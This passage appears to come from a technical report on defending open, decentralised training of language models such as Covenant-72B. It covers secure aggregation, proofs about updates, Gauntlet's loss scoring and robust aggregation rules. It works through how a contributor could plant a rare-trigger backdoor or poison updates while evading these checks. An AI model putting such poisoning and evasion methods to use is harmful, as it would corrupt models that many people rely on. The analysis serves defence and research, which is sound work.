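These attacks work because the processors encrypt memory predictably. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats. Fixing this would require new hardware. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to withstand this sort of physical tampering. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties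 of large models, also excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign the identity number of every processor in its care. A validator can then confirm that a machine is in, say, a guarded data centre, and this step adds about 5 milliseconds to the usual check. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted ones. Both proposals reintroduce a list of approved machines. A network could still let anyone take part by renting a listed machine, but it would depend on the data centres and exclude people who want to use their own hardware.

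The Ritual essay also points out that giving the same work to several operators helps a network catch wrong results but makes secrets harder to keep. If they all hold the same secret, one dishonest operator can leak it.

### Hiding each update in the sum

An update can reveal something about the data behind it, so a hospital that stores its records in-house may still want to keep its updates secret. Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) described the standard method in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

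Suppose three hospitals have pseudo-gradients of 0.03, 0.06 and 0 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its pseudo-gradient and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second hospitals choose 5, the first and third choose 2, and the second and third choose 7.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | +5 + 2 | 7.03 |
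| Second | 0.06 | −5 + 7 | 2.06 |
| Third | 0 | −2 − 7 | −9.00 |
| Sum | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The masks cancel, and the server gets the right average of 0.03. Real systems use integers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number looks completely random. The hospitals also give one another pieces of their secrets, so if one drops out, the others can remove its masks. With about a thousand participants and a million numbers each, Bonawitz and colleagues found that a participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

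Masks hide a vandal's update just as well as an honest one. If a fourth participant sends 3.00, the sum becomes 3.09, and the server can't tell who caused it. It also can't measure how one update affects the loss, compare updates or detect that Carol has copied a neighbour's. The network can therefore no longer base a contributor's influence, wₖ in the formula for the new weights, on that contributor's update.

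The standard masks also interfere with compression. A contributor to Covenant-72B sends only its largest changes, but which weights it picks could reveal something about its data. To hide the selection too, the contributor would have to send a masked number for all 72 billion weights. At 16 bits each, that would be 144 gigabytes instead of 2 gigabytes. Masking works better with adapters because they're small even without compression.

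### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A contributor can prove facts about its update without revealing it. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2023) have each participant commit to every number in its update and prove that no number exceeds a limit, or that the length of the whole update doesn't. The commitments can be added together like the updates, so the server can confirm that the numbers covered by the proofs are the ones in the sum. If the limit on each number were 0.1, the vandal's 3.00 would fail.

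*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) can enforce any rule that the participants write down in advance as a calculation. Each participant splits its update into random-looking pieces and gives one to each of the others, who together check the rule without reconstructing the update. The server then leaves out the updates that fail. With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, a round of training a small handwritten-digit classifier took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. However, well over half of the participants must be honest, which is hard to guarantee against a Sybil attack.

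These proofs require a lot of communication and computation for large models. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduced the communication by a factor of more than 30, and its proofs add about a tenth to the data that each participant sends. Computing a proof still takes up to 80 seconds for 250,000 numbers, about the size of an adapter for a single large matrix. If the time grew in proportion, computing a proof for an update to all of Covenant-72B's weights would take almost nine months.

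A size limit stops an attacker from wrecking the model in one round, but it allows a change in any direction. If each update can have length up to 1 and the network averages 20 of them, an attacker can move the model by 0.05 every round. In the earlier example, steady pushes of that size added up to as much as the honest variation after 400 rounds. A tighter limit could reject unusual but honest updates.

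Lycklama and colleagues found a more basic reason why limits on updates don't stop every attack. A useful model has to learn from rare examples, and an attacker's trigger can look like one of them. A limit strict enough to block every backdoor might also prevent the model from learning from rare cases that only one hospital has in its data.

### Valid proofs about bad data

Like replay, these methods don't detect poisoned training data. Alice can commit to her poisoned documents, run the official software on an attested machine, prove every training step and keep her update within the size limit, and all her proofs will be valid.

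Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a trainer can also bias the model through its choice of random seed. A network can prevent that by choosing the seed itself. They instead prove that the model is close to the best one possible for the committed data, however the trainer found it. This works for simpler models whose training has a single best solution, but not for neural networks in general. Poisoned data would also still change which model is best.

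A proof can cover the data if the network can state its rule as a calculation. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects another company of training on its customer records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the company proves for each of its training examples whether it is among them. Neither side reveals any data. In tests on simple statistical models, this took 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per example. However, the company commits to its data in two forms, one for the training proof and one for the comparison, and nothing yet forces the two to contain the same data.

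An open network could use a similar method to require every training document to come from an approved collection. That would keep out Alice's documents unless they were already in the collection. No such collection exists for private hospital records.

The frontier blueprint suggests another kind of rule, in which a trainer proves that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the trainer's data. In a large dataset, 250 poisoned documents could stay below that limit even if the classifier flagged all of them.

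## Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

A validator can also score an update without checking how the contributor produced it. It applies the update to its own copy of the model, measures the loss before and after, and favours updates that lower the loss. The validator needs only the shared weights, the update and some test text, not the leftovers and running averages on the contributor's machine. Gauntlet, the scoring system used to train Covenant-72B, works this way.

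### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin and colleagues define the score of an update Δ as

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ the shared weights, D a random sample of the training text and β the size of the test step. If the loss is 2.500 before the step and 2.497 after it, the update scores 0.003. A malicious participant's update that raises the loss to 2.600 scores −0.100.

The test step is smaller than the step the network takes with the average of all accepted updates. A single update is noisier than an average, and a larger test step made negative scores more likely and the rankings less consistent.

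Scoring an update takes much less computation than replaying the training, because the validator runs the model without training it and can use a small sample. If it tested one Covenant-72B update on 100 passages of the contributor's assigned text and 100 random passages, before and after applying the update, it would do about 2% of the arithmetic that the contributor did.

Scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a contributor that does the same thing each time. However, Lidin and colleagues found that the order of the scores within a round was a good guide to quality. Gauntlet therefore picks a few contributors at random each round, ranks them by score and passes the order to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, two contributors' ratings can be compared even if the validator has never scored them in the same round.

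### Copiers and stragglers

The validator can't detect Carol's copied update from the loss score alone, so it scores each update twice, once on the contributor's assigned text and once on random text from elsewhere. Training usually helps most on the text the model has just seen, so an honest update should do better on the assigned text than on the random text. Carol's update has no such advantage, because she copied it from a neighbour who trained on different text.

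One comparison proves little, so the validator keeps a running average, μ, for each contributor:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The last term is +1 if the update did better on the assigned text and −1 if it did worse. A γ close to 1 makes μ change slowly. If an honest contributor wins nine comparisons out of ten, its μ settles around 0.8. Carol wins about half of hers, so her μ stays near zero. The validator multiplies each OpenSkill rating by μ, so Carol's good loss scores earn her very little.

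The comparison records which score is higher but not by how much, so Carol might pass by copying an update and adding a little training on her own portion. It also cannot show that a contributor used only the assigned text. Alice could train on her whole portion and also on her poisoned documents.

Gauntlet also runs checks that take less computation on more contributors. An update must arrive within a short window at the end of the round and have the right format. The contributor also sends two weights from each of the model's tensors (its blocks of numbers), so that the validator can tell whether the contributor's copy of the model is up to date. In Gauntlet's first live run, every round moved each weight up or down by exactly the step size. The average gap between the contributor's weights and the validator's, divided by the step size, therefore shows roughly how many rounds behind the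 contributor is. A contributor fails the check if the gap is more than three steps.

Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its value. The validator runs these checks on the current leaders in every round, so it can quickly drop any that go offline.

Only the contributors with the highest final scores influence the model, and they do so equally. Pay is proportional to the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest score. Someone with a lead of 2 therefore earns four times as much as someone with a lead of 1, and twice as much as two identities with a lead of 1 each. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage people to use all their hardware for one strong identity.

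### The first live run

The first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validator scored five contributors and the network combined the updates of the top 15. About 200 graphics chips took part and each round lasted 84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the project. If each chip had a different owner, the validator would have scored each contributor about once every 56 minutes.

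Lidin and colleagues compared the model from the open run with one they trained conventionally, using AdamW, for the same number of rounds. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model completes everyday descriptions. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the open model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the open model scored 59.2% and the conventional one 58.9%.

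The two models may not have been trained on the same amount of text. The conventional one was trained on 120 billion tokens, while Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the open run used between 100 and 200 billion. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the same team, explains that nobody can count contributors' tokens exactly because they send only pseudo-gradients.

The team's simulation, in which extra text helped, also included a contributor who paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The raw scores fluctuated from step to step, but this contributor soon had a lower rating than the others. None of the simulated contributors was trying to harm the model.

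For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues kept the loss score and OpenSkill but changed some rules. An update that helped more on random text than on its assigned text received a negative score. They raised the limit on accepted updates from 15 to 20. They also allowed assigned text to overlap, which may have made copying harder to detect between contributors who shared some of their text. The first run had given every update the same length before combining them, whereas Covenant-72B scaled them relative to the median length.

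### Rewarding improvements on the recipe

Verde and proof-of-learning would reject Bob's extra training. Lidin and colleagues knew of both methods but wanted contributors to compete on such improvements, including better data and training settings, so they scored updates by their usefulness.

There is some evidence that this worked. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster than in conventional training, which suggests that contributors did more than run the standard script. Learn Bittensor warns newcomers that running it isn't enough to keep a place in the network.

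The benefit may have been smaller at a larger scale. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports the team's view that, in its largest run, the token's price and the cost of B200 chips left contributors little room to optimise, and performance stopped improving compared with the smaller runs. If everyone ends up running nearly the same code, there is less reason to tolerate departures from it.

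Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that under Gauntlet, a malicious contributor may still do something the scores don't detect, or may send one very bad update before its rating falls.

One Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole network by sending updates with very large numbers, and Learn Bittensor reports that the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Scaling all updates to the same length prevents this attack. With 15 updates, each then has one-fifteenth of the total influence. That share can still decide which way a weight moves if the honest updates nearly cancel out. Attacks that go undetected are harder to prevent, because a malicious update can deserve its good score.

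### What an average can hide

Suppose an update improves the model on ordinary inputs but makes it much worse on inputs that contain a trigger. Let q be the share of test inputs with the trigger, d the amount by which the loss falls on the others, and M the amount by which it rises on the triggered ones. The score is then

score = (1 − q)d − qM

This is positive as long as

q < d / (d + M)

If d = 0.01 and M = 5, the loss on triggered inputs rises by 5. The model then gives the correct next token about 1/148 of its previous probability, so it is practically useless on those inputs. The score still stays positive until q exceeds 0.01 ÷ 5.01, or about 0.2% (one test input in 500).

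Dave chooses the trigger, so he can pick a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text. If the phrase occurs in one passage in a million, it lowers his expected score from 0.01 to about 0.009995, which is far too little to affect his rank. He also passes Gauntlet's other checks, since he trained on his assigned text and has an up-to-date copy of the model. The network will therefore use his update and pay him for it.

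A larger test sample doesn't solve the problem. dendriteholdings' Teutonic competition tests more thoroughly than Gauntlet. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* gives its sample size as 10,000 for each rival model. dendriteholdings explains that the evaluator runs the current best model and its rival on the same passages and calculates the difference in loss for each passage. It then randomly resamples these differences 10,000 times, averages each resample, and uses the spread of the averages to find a cautious lower estimate of the improvement.

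Averaging the improvement in loss over many passages reduces noise. Suppose the true average improvement is 0.01 and the improvement on a single passage typically differs from it by 0.1. With 100 passages, the uncertainty in the average is also about 0.01, so a model that is no better could easily look like an improvement. With 10,000 passages, the uncertainty falls to 0.001.

Even so, 10,000 passages will almost certainly not include Dave's one-in-a-million trigger. If it did appear once, it would lower the score from 0.01 to 0.0095, and the update would still look good. The evaluator would have a more accurate average, but the trigger barely affects it.

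An update can also do hidden damage without a secret trigger. If one test passage in 1,000 is in Icelandic, an update that lowers the loss on every other passage by 0.01 can raise the loss on the Icelandic one by almost 10 and still get a positive score. A validator can guard against this by scoring Icelandic separately, but it can't separately score a phrase that only Dave knows.

### Earlier scores run by a server

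Gauntlet's basic idea is older than open training of language models. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, scored the gradients that a central server receives from its workers:

score = loss before − loss after − ρ × (length of the update)²

The last term, weighted by ρ, penalises large updates because they can do more harm. The server discards the b lowest-scoring of the m workers' updates and averages the rest.

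Many defences require most workers to be honest, but Zeno requires only one honest worker, as long as b is at least the number of faulty workers. The best update overall must score at least as well as the best honest one, the second best at least as well as the second-best honest one, and so on. A faulty update can therefore be accepted only if it scores at least as well as an honest one.

Xie and colleagues tested this with 20 workers training a small image classifier. When 12 of them sent their gradients with the sign reversed, Zeno was the only method tested that kept training from collapsing. The server needed four test images per round, and it drew them after the updates had arrived so that nobody could tailor an update to them.

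Xie and colleagues describe the faulty updates that pass the test as harmless, which is reasonable if harm means slower training or a higher average loss. But by the calculation above, passing the test doesn't show that an update with a rare trigger is harmless.

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server trains alongside the contributors, using a small set of clean examples. It compares the direction of each contributor's update with its own, using cosine similarity, and ignores updates whose similarity is negative. It scales the others to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by similarity. If three updates have similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, their weights are 80%, 20% and zero.

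With about 100 clean examples, FLTrust worked even when most of the contributors were malicious. In one test on handwritten digits, 60% of them colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust, and the model misread 4% of the digits, the same as a model trained without an attack. Cao and colleagues also found that the method withstood a backdoor attack in which the attackers multiply their updates to outweigh everyone else's. However, the attack designed against FLTrust tried to push the whole model in the wrong direction, not to hide a trigger in an otherwise useful update.

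FLTrust would be hard to apply to a run like Covenant-72B. The server would have to train its own update every round, whereas Gauntlet only has to run the model. Honest updates from long local training can also be almost perpendicular to one another, as the DiLoCo experiments showed. The similarities would then be close to zero, and FLTrust might discard many honest updates just because their similarity was slightly negative.

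### When contributors have different data

All these scores depend on the validator having the right test data. Zeno's guarantee assumes that the server's sample represents the whole task. When Xie and colleagues gave each worker different data, faulty gradients became harder to tell from honest ones. Training with Zeno still made reasonable progress, but the server in that experiment had access to the entire dataset. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works only if the clean examples don't differ too much from the contributors' data.

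Suppose a validator for a group of hospitals scores each update by how much it lowers the average loss on a set of test cases. One hospital's update lowers the loss by 0.5 on a rare disease that makes up 1% of the cases, and raises it by 0.01 on the other 99%. The score is 0.005 − 0.0099, or −0.0049, so the validator rejects the update even though it may be the only one that teaches the model about the disease. Averaging hides large benefits to a small group, just as it hides large harms.

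The validator could give the rare disease more weight, but it would need examples of the disease. The validator also couldn't run Gauntlet's test for copying, which requires the text each contributor trained on.

### Playing to the score

Contributors who earn money from a score will look for ways to raise it. One way is to take smaller training steps, which often lower the loss immediately but slow later progress. Lidin and colleagues mention that contributors may have tuned their settings for these immediate gains, and Gauntlet does not score an update's value a thousand rounds later.

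Some contributors do good work until they have a high rating and then switch off their machines. A rating that changes slowly is less affected by noise, but it also stays high for a while after they stop. Learn Bittensor lists this among the network's problems, along with copying and updates that help only on the contributor's own text. The fast checks catch machines that stop sending updates, and scoring on random text catches overfitted updates.

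Paid contributors can find loopholes quickly. When Covenant AI launched Crusades, a separate contest with rewards, participants "broke it" within a day, according to TAO Daily, and the team had to start again with a new version. That loophole was evidently easy to notice, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor has good reason to keep the scores looking normal.

### Who scores the validator

A dishonest validator could give a friend's update a high score or exclude a rival's. Zeno and FLTrust assume an honest server. In Gauntlet's first run, several validators could submit scores after staking tokens they could lose for misconduct, and the blockchain combined the scores to set the payments. But for simplicity, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the list of top contributors and told newcomers where to download the model.

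According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), the blockchain pays validators more the closer their scores are to those of the stake-weighted majority. This discourages arbitrary scores. But if one validator discovered Dave's trigger and marked him down while the others continued to rate him highly, it would probably lose income. The payment rule also gives validators an incentive to copy other validators' scores instead of computing their own.

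Outsiders can check some of the scores because contributors' updates and the training text are public. Anyone with a machine that can run the model could repeat a test if they had the shared weights and the sample the validator used. They would learn whether the validator reported the loss correctly, but their test would miss anything the validator's test misses.

### Can lost pay deter poisoning?

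A network could hold back contributors' pay and confiscate it from anyone caught cheating, as Lin and Zhang propose for model answers. To deter cheating, the expected loss of pay must at least equal the gain from cheating.

Scoring an update by its effect on the loss should work against free riders. A free rider wants the payment for a round of training, so they can't gain more than that payment. The network can also measure how often it catches copied updates by submitting some itself.

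The network has no reliable estimate of either the chance of detecting a backdoor or the attacker's gain from it. It can plant test triggers and count how many it finds, but the result may be a poor guide to its chance of finding a trigger that an attacker designed to escape the same tests. The attacker's gain depends on what they can do with the finished model. A hidden way to make the model write insecure code could be worth far more than any contributor earns from training it.

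According to Learn Bittensor, top contributors earn up to 28 TAO, the network's token, per day. That is about $8,200 at the $294 price The Block reported in April 2026. If the network held back a week's pay and had a 1% chance of finding the backdoor in that time, Dave's expected loss would be about $580. To deter someone who expected to make $1 million from a backdoor, the network would have to hold back $100 million at the same odds.

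Lin and Zhang's scheme requires a verdict before the network releases the money, but an attacker can leave a backdoor unused until long after the last payment. If someone eventually discovers the trigger, the network could test its saved copies of the model to find the round in which the behaviour appeared, then test that round's updates one by one. By then Dave may have sold his tokens and abandoned the identity. He could also have spread the change over many rounds.

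The conclusion that penalties can't be relied on against poisoning is an inference, because Lin and Zhang analysed a market for answers and didn't test their scheme on training updates. Held-back pay would still deter an attacker with little to gain, and needing expensive hardware raises everyone's costs. But the network's payments help Dave cover those costs as long as his updates score well.

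## Comparing updates with one another

The reliability of a loss score depends on the test text used to compute it. A validator can also compare the updates with one another, which requires no test text. If most contributors are honest, the network can use robust aggregation, which combines their updates in a way that limits how far a dishonest minority can move the result. The network doesn't need to identify who is honest to do this.

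### Replacing the average

A plain average lets any one contributor choose the result, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose three honest contributors send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight. A fourth who knows these values can make the average 5 by sending 17, which brings the total to 20.

The network takes the median, or middle value, separately for each weight. With four values, the median is the average of the middle two, here 0.9 and 1.0, so the result is 0.95. The attacker would get the same result by sending minus a million.

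The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious contributors the network is meant to withstand. With f = 1, it drops −100 and 1.1 and again gives 0.95. The two rules are the same calculation when there are four contributors, as *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out.

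Krum, a method from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole update. For each of the n updates, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. If five contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −100, and f is 1, each total covers the two nearest values. The totals are 0.05, 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 and more than 20,000, so Krum keeps 1.0.

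Krum counts only the distances to near neighbours because two attackers working together could defeat a rule that counted every distance. If the honest values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker can send −100 and the other −24.25, the average of the other four. The average of a set of values has the smallest total squared distance to them, so that rule would pick −24.25. Krum's guarantee requires n to be larger than 2f + 2, which means at least five contributors for one attacker and seven for two.

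A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which is about small groups of hospitals, follows the usual practice of keeping n − f updates. In the example with five contributors, the average is then 1.075.

In norm clipping, the network shortens any update longer than a set limit to that limit, keeping its direction, and then averages all the updates. With a limit of 2, the −100 becomes −2 and the average of the four values is 0.25. The median is closer to the honest values, but clipping handles each update separately and takes hardly more computation than averaging.

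Clipping also suits compressed updates better than taking the median does. Each contributor to Covenant-72B sent changes for only one weight in 64. With 20 updates, the median change would be zero for every weight that fewer than ten contributors had changed, so almost the whole model would stay the same unless nearly all of them picked the same weights. Rescaling whole updates, as Covenant-72B did, avoids this problem.

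### Hiding inside the honest spread

Now suppose two attackers both send 0.9. The five values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 0.9, while the median of the honest values is 1.0. The attackers look ordinary because an honest contributor sent the same number.

| Rule | Honest values and −100 | Honest values and two more at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −24.25 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.90 |
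| Trimmed mean, with f equal to the number of attackers | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Krum, with too few contributors for its guarantee | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.90 |
| Norm clipping with a limit of 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The honest average is 1.0, so in the second case the plain average comes closer to it than the median does.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this weakness into a general attack. The attackers compute honest updates from their own data and use them to estimate each weight's average and standard deviation, a measure of how widely honest values spread around the average. They then all send the average plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. They don't need to see anyone else's update to do this.

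Suppose 24 of 50 contributors are malicious and all send a value one standard deviation above the honest average. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about four of the 26 honest contributors will send a higher value and about 22 will send a lower one. The median of all 50 values is then the value the attackers sent.

Krum has a different weakness, which comes from the number of weights. Suppose honest values for each weight vary independently with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2σ² per weight. If an attacker submits the honest average with every weight shifted by half a standard deviation, the squared distance from that update to each honest one is only about 1.25σ² per weight. A single attacker can therefore get Krum to select a malicious update, because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

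Baruch and colleagues report that when 20% of contributors attacked this way, an image classifier's accuracy fell by 50%. The attackers could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

Tiny changes to each weight can add up to a large update, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes in discussing the median and trimmed mean. For example, shifting all 72 billion weights of Covenant-72B by 0.001 gives an update of length about 268. In the worst case, the median's error grows with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

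Statisticians have more accurate rules for data with many dimensions, but *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives their computing time as roughly the square of the number of weights. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 5 × 10²¹ operations per round, a thousand times as many as one contributor uses for training.

These attacks can go only as far as honest contributors disagree, so a network can weaken them by making honest updates more alike. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses contributors who all draw on the same kind of data. Under the trimmed mean, the error that attackers can cause is roughly proportional to

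α / √n

where α is the malicious share of contributors and n is now the number of examples behind each update. Using four times as many examples halves the room for an attack.

### Using past rounds

As *Learning from History* proved, rules that look only at the current round can't stop small pushes from adding up, and this includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The paper's remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

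new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest gradient

With β at 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients, which makes a constant push about three times as large relative to the variation among honest gradients.

The network then combines the running averages using centred clipping, which limits how far each contributor's average can be from the previous round's result. If that result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are unchanged, while −100 is replaced by 0.5. The four values then average 0.875, which is much closer to the honest contributors' average of 1.0 than the 0.25 from ordinary clipping.

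In tests on an image classifier with 25 contributors, momentum improved nearly every rule against several attacks, and centred clipping did best overall. The proven guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. It holds when at most 10% of contributors are malicious, and at that share it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between honest updates.

### When honest contributors disagree

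Rules that rely on middle values can be inaccurate even when nobody attacks. For example, if an odd number of contributors each send either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is close to zero, but the median is always 1 or −1.

*Learning from History* found the same problem in a test with handwritten digits. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each of the remaining digits was half as common as the one before. The 16 contributors were all honest and used one image per step. With the median or Krum, the model reached only 75% accuracy because it learned just the two most common digits. According to the paper, language data may cause similar trouble because rare examples can produce unusually large gradients.

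When contributors all draw on the same data, larger batches solve this problem because each batch then contains a similar mix of examples. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that larger batches don't help when each contributor holds a different kind of data, as hospitals often do.

They also describe an attack that exploits such differences. The attackers all copy one honest contributor's update, so the network can't filter them out without also rejecting the original. Carol copies to get paid, but several contributors like her could do the same damage unintentionally. In the experiment, five of 25 contributors copied an honest one. The third and fourth columns are for honest contributors who each had different digits.

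| Rule | Accuracy with similar data | Accuracy with different data | Different data, averaged in pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The last column shows bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Pairing the updates halves the variance between honest groups. But one malicious update can contaminate a whole pair, so five malicious contributors out of 20 can spoil up to five of the ten pairs, and no rule works when half of its inputs are bad.

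Some error is unavoidable whichever rule the network uses. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its worst case:

κ = (squared distance from the rule's result to the honest average) ÷ (variance of the honest updates)

For every possible rule, κ is at least f / (n − 2f).

To see why, suppose 15 of 20 contributors send 0 and five send 1. If the five are malicious, the 15 honest contributors agree exactly, and any sensible rule should return 0. But the five might be honest hospitals with unusual patients, and five of the contributors who sent 0 might be malicious. The honest average is then one third and the variance is two ninths. The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same 20 numbers, so its squared error is one ninth, or half the variance. The formula gives the same ratio, 5 / (20 − 10) = 0.5. With nine malicious contributors,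 the minimum error rises to 4.5 times the variance, and with ten the error has no limit.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had already proved that κ is finite for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Many practitioners already preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that its κ is finite too. With five malicious contributors out of 20, their formulas put its κ between 2 and 5.8, which is at least four times the lowest value any method can achieve.

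Differences between honest contributors can also lower the number of attackers that a network can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allow the squared differences between honest gradients to be as large as

G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

G covers differences that remain even when the average gradient is zero, and B covers differences that grow with it. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a good result unless

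f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

If B is zero, the limit is the usual one half. If B is 1, fewer than a third of the contributors can be malicious, or at most six out of 20. If B is 2, the limit is a sixth, or at most three out of 20.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that the otherwise unavoidable error can be avoided if a model is large enough to fit every honest contributor's data perfectly. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero as training nears its end, so honest contributors agree more closely and malicious updates are easier to detect. This may work for a large classifier trained repeatedly on a small dataset, but it seems unlikely to help in pretraining a language model, which never predicts all of its text perfectly. In the DiLoCo experiments, honest updates pointed in less similar directions as training went on.

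### Who makes up the majority

These rules all require malicious contributors to be a minority, but in an open network one party can register many times. With 20 updates, a party that controls 11 of them can set every median. Covenant-72B accepted an average of 16.9 updates per round, so nine identities would often have been enough for a majority.

*Learning from History* also assumes that the same contributors stay malicious throughout. If a different group could attack each round, the paper's proof about forgetful rules would apply to every rule, and training could never reach the best model. The paper suggests registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, to stop people from posing as someone else. That would keep the count of contributors accurate, but the network would no longer be open to anonymous contributors.

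Even if a network requires expensive hardware, a party can copy one honest update and submit it under ten names. Robust aggregation therefore depends on a separate test for copying, such as Gauntlet's. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so it rules out both robust aggregation and tests for copying.

### The case for simple defences

Some researchers think these theoretical limits matter little in practice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, looked at federations run by large companies, such as the one that trains Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Researchers often assume that attackers control a quarter or even half of the participants. For an app with about a billion installations, a quarter would be 250 million phones.

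An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, or take over a botnet and keep it hidden. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords. An insider at the company might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

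Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on at most 0.1% of phones. Sending arbitrary updates requires breaking into the phone itself, so they put that limit at 0.01%. They tested attacks at these percentages on three datasets with between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, using published attacks and stronger ones of their own.

With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. They also ran a slow attack for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants sending arbitrary updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm clipping fell by less than five points. They concluded that norm clipping, which needs the least computation of the three, is enough. Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, and a round with 5,000 participants has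 about 12.5 million pairs.

Much of the protection comes from the server picking only a few phones each round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues even found plain averaging surprisingly robust, but this evidence is less convincing. For one handwriting dataset and 0.01% malicious phones, their paper reports an accuracy loss of about two percentage points in one place and ten in another. They also measured the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so an attack that ruined the model late could appear almost harmless.

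The argument is also strong for groups of hospitals or banks. These institutions have signed contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk criminal charges if they hack a partner. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could control such an institution's updates for long. They found that poisoning only the training data was ineffective in this setting, even when updates were simply averaged.

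An open network lacks most of these conditions. If it accepts 20 updates, a single identity can supply 5% of them, which is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for arbitrary updates. The network also has no large pool of honest participants to dilute the attackers. The Covenant-72B training run accepted about 70% of the updates it received, so an attacker with good scores could take part in most rounds.

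The contributor doesn't have to break into anything either, because it owns the machine and the network gives it the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the company has already dealt with Sybil attacks. They argue that if someone could run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix that before using federated learning.

Controlling many identities that really train is more expensive in an open network than in a phone app, because eight B200 chips cost far more than a $25 phone. But if just two of 20 contributors are malicious, they make up 10% of the network, and Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacks on norm clipping became effective at that share.

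Their finding that simple rules often do as well as complicated ones may still apply. When 10% of participants were malicious, the trimmed mean did worse than clipping on the handwriting data, despite having a stronger theoretical guarantee. However, they studied only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so their conclusion doesn't cover backdoors like Dave's.

### Monitoring signals between layers

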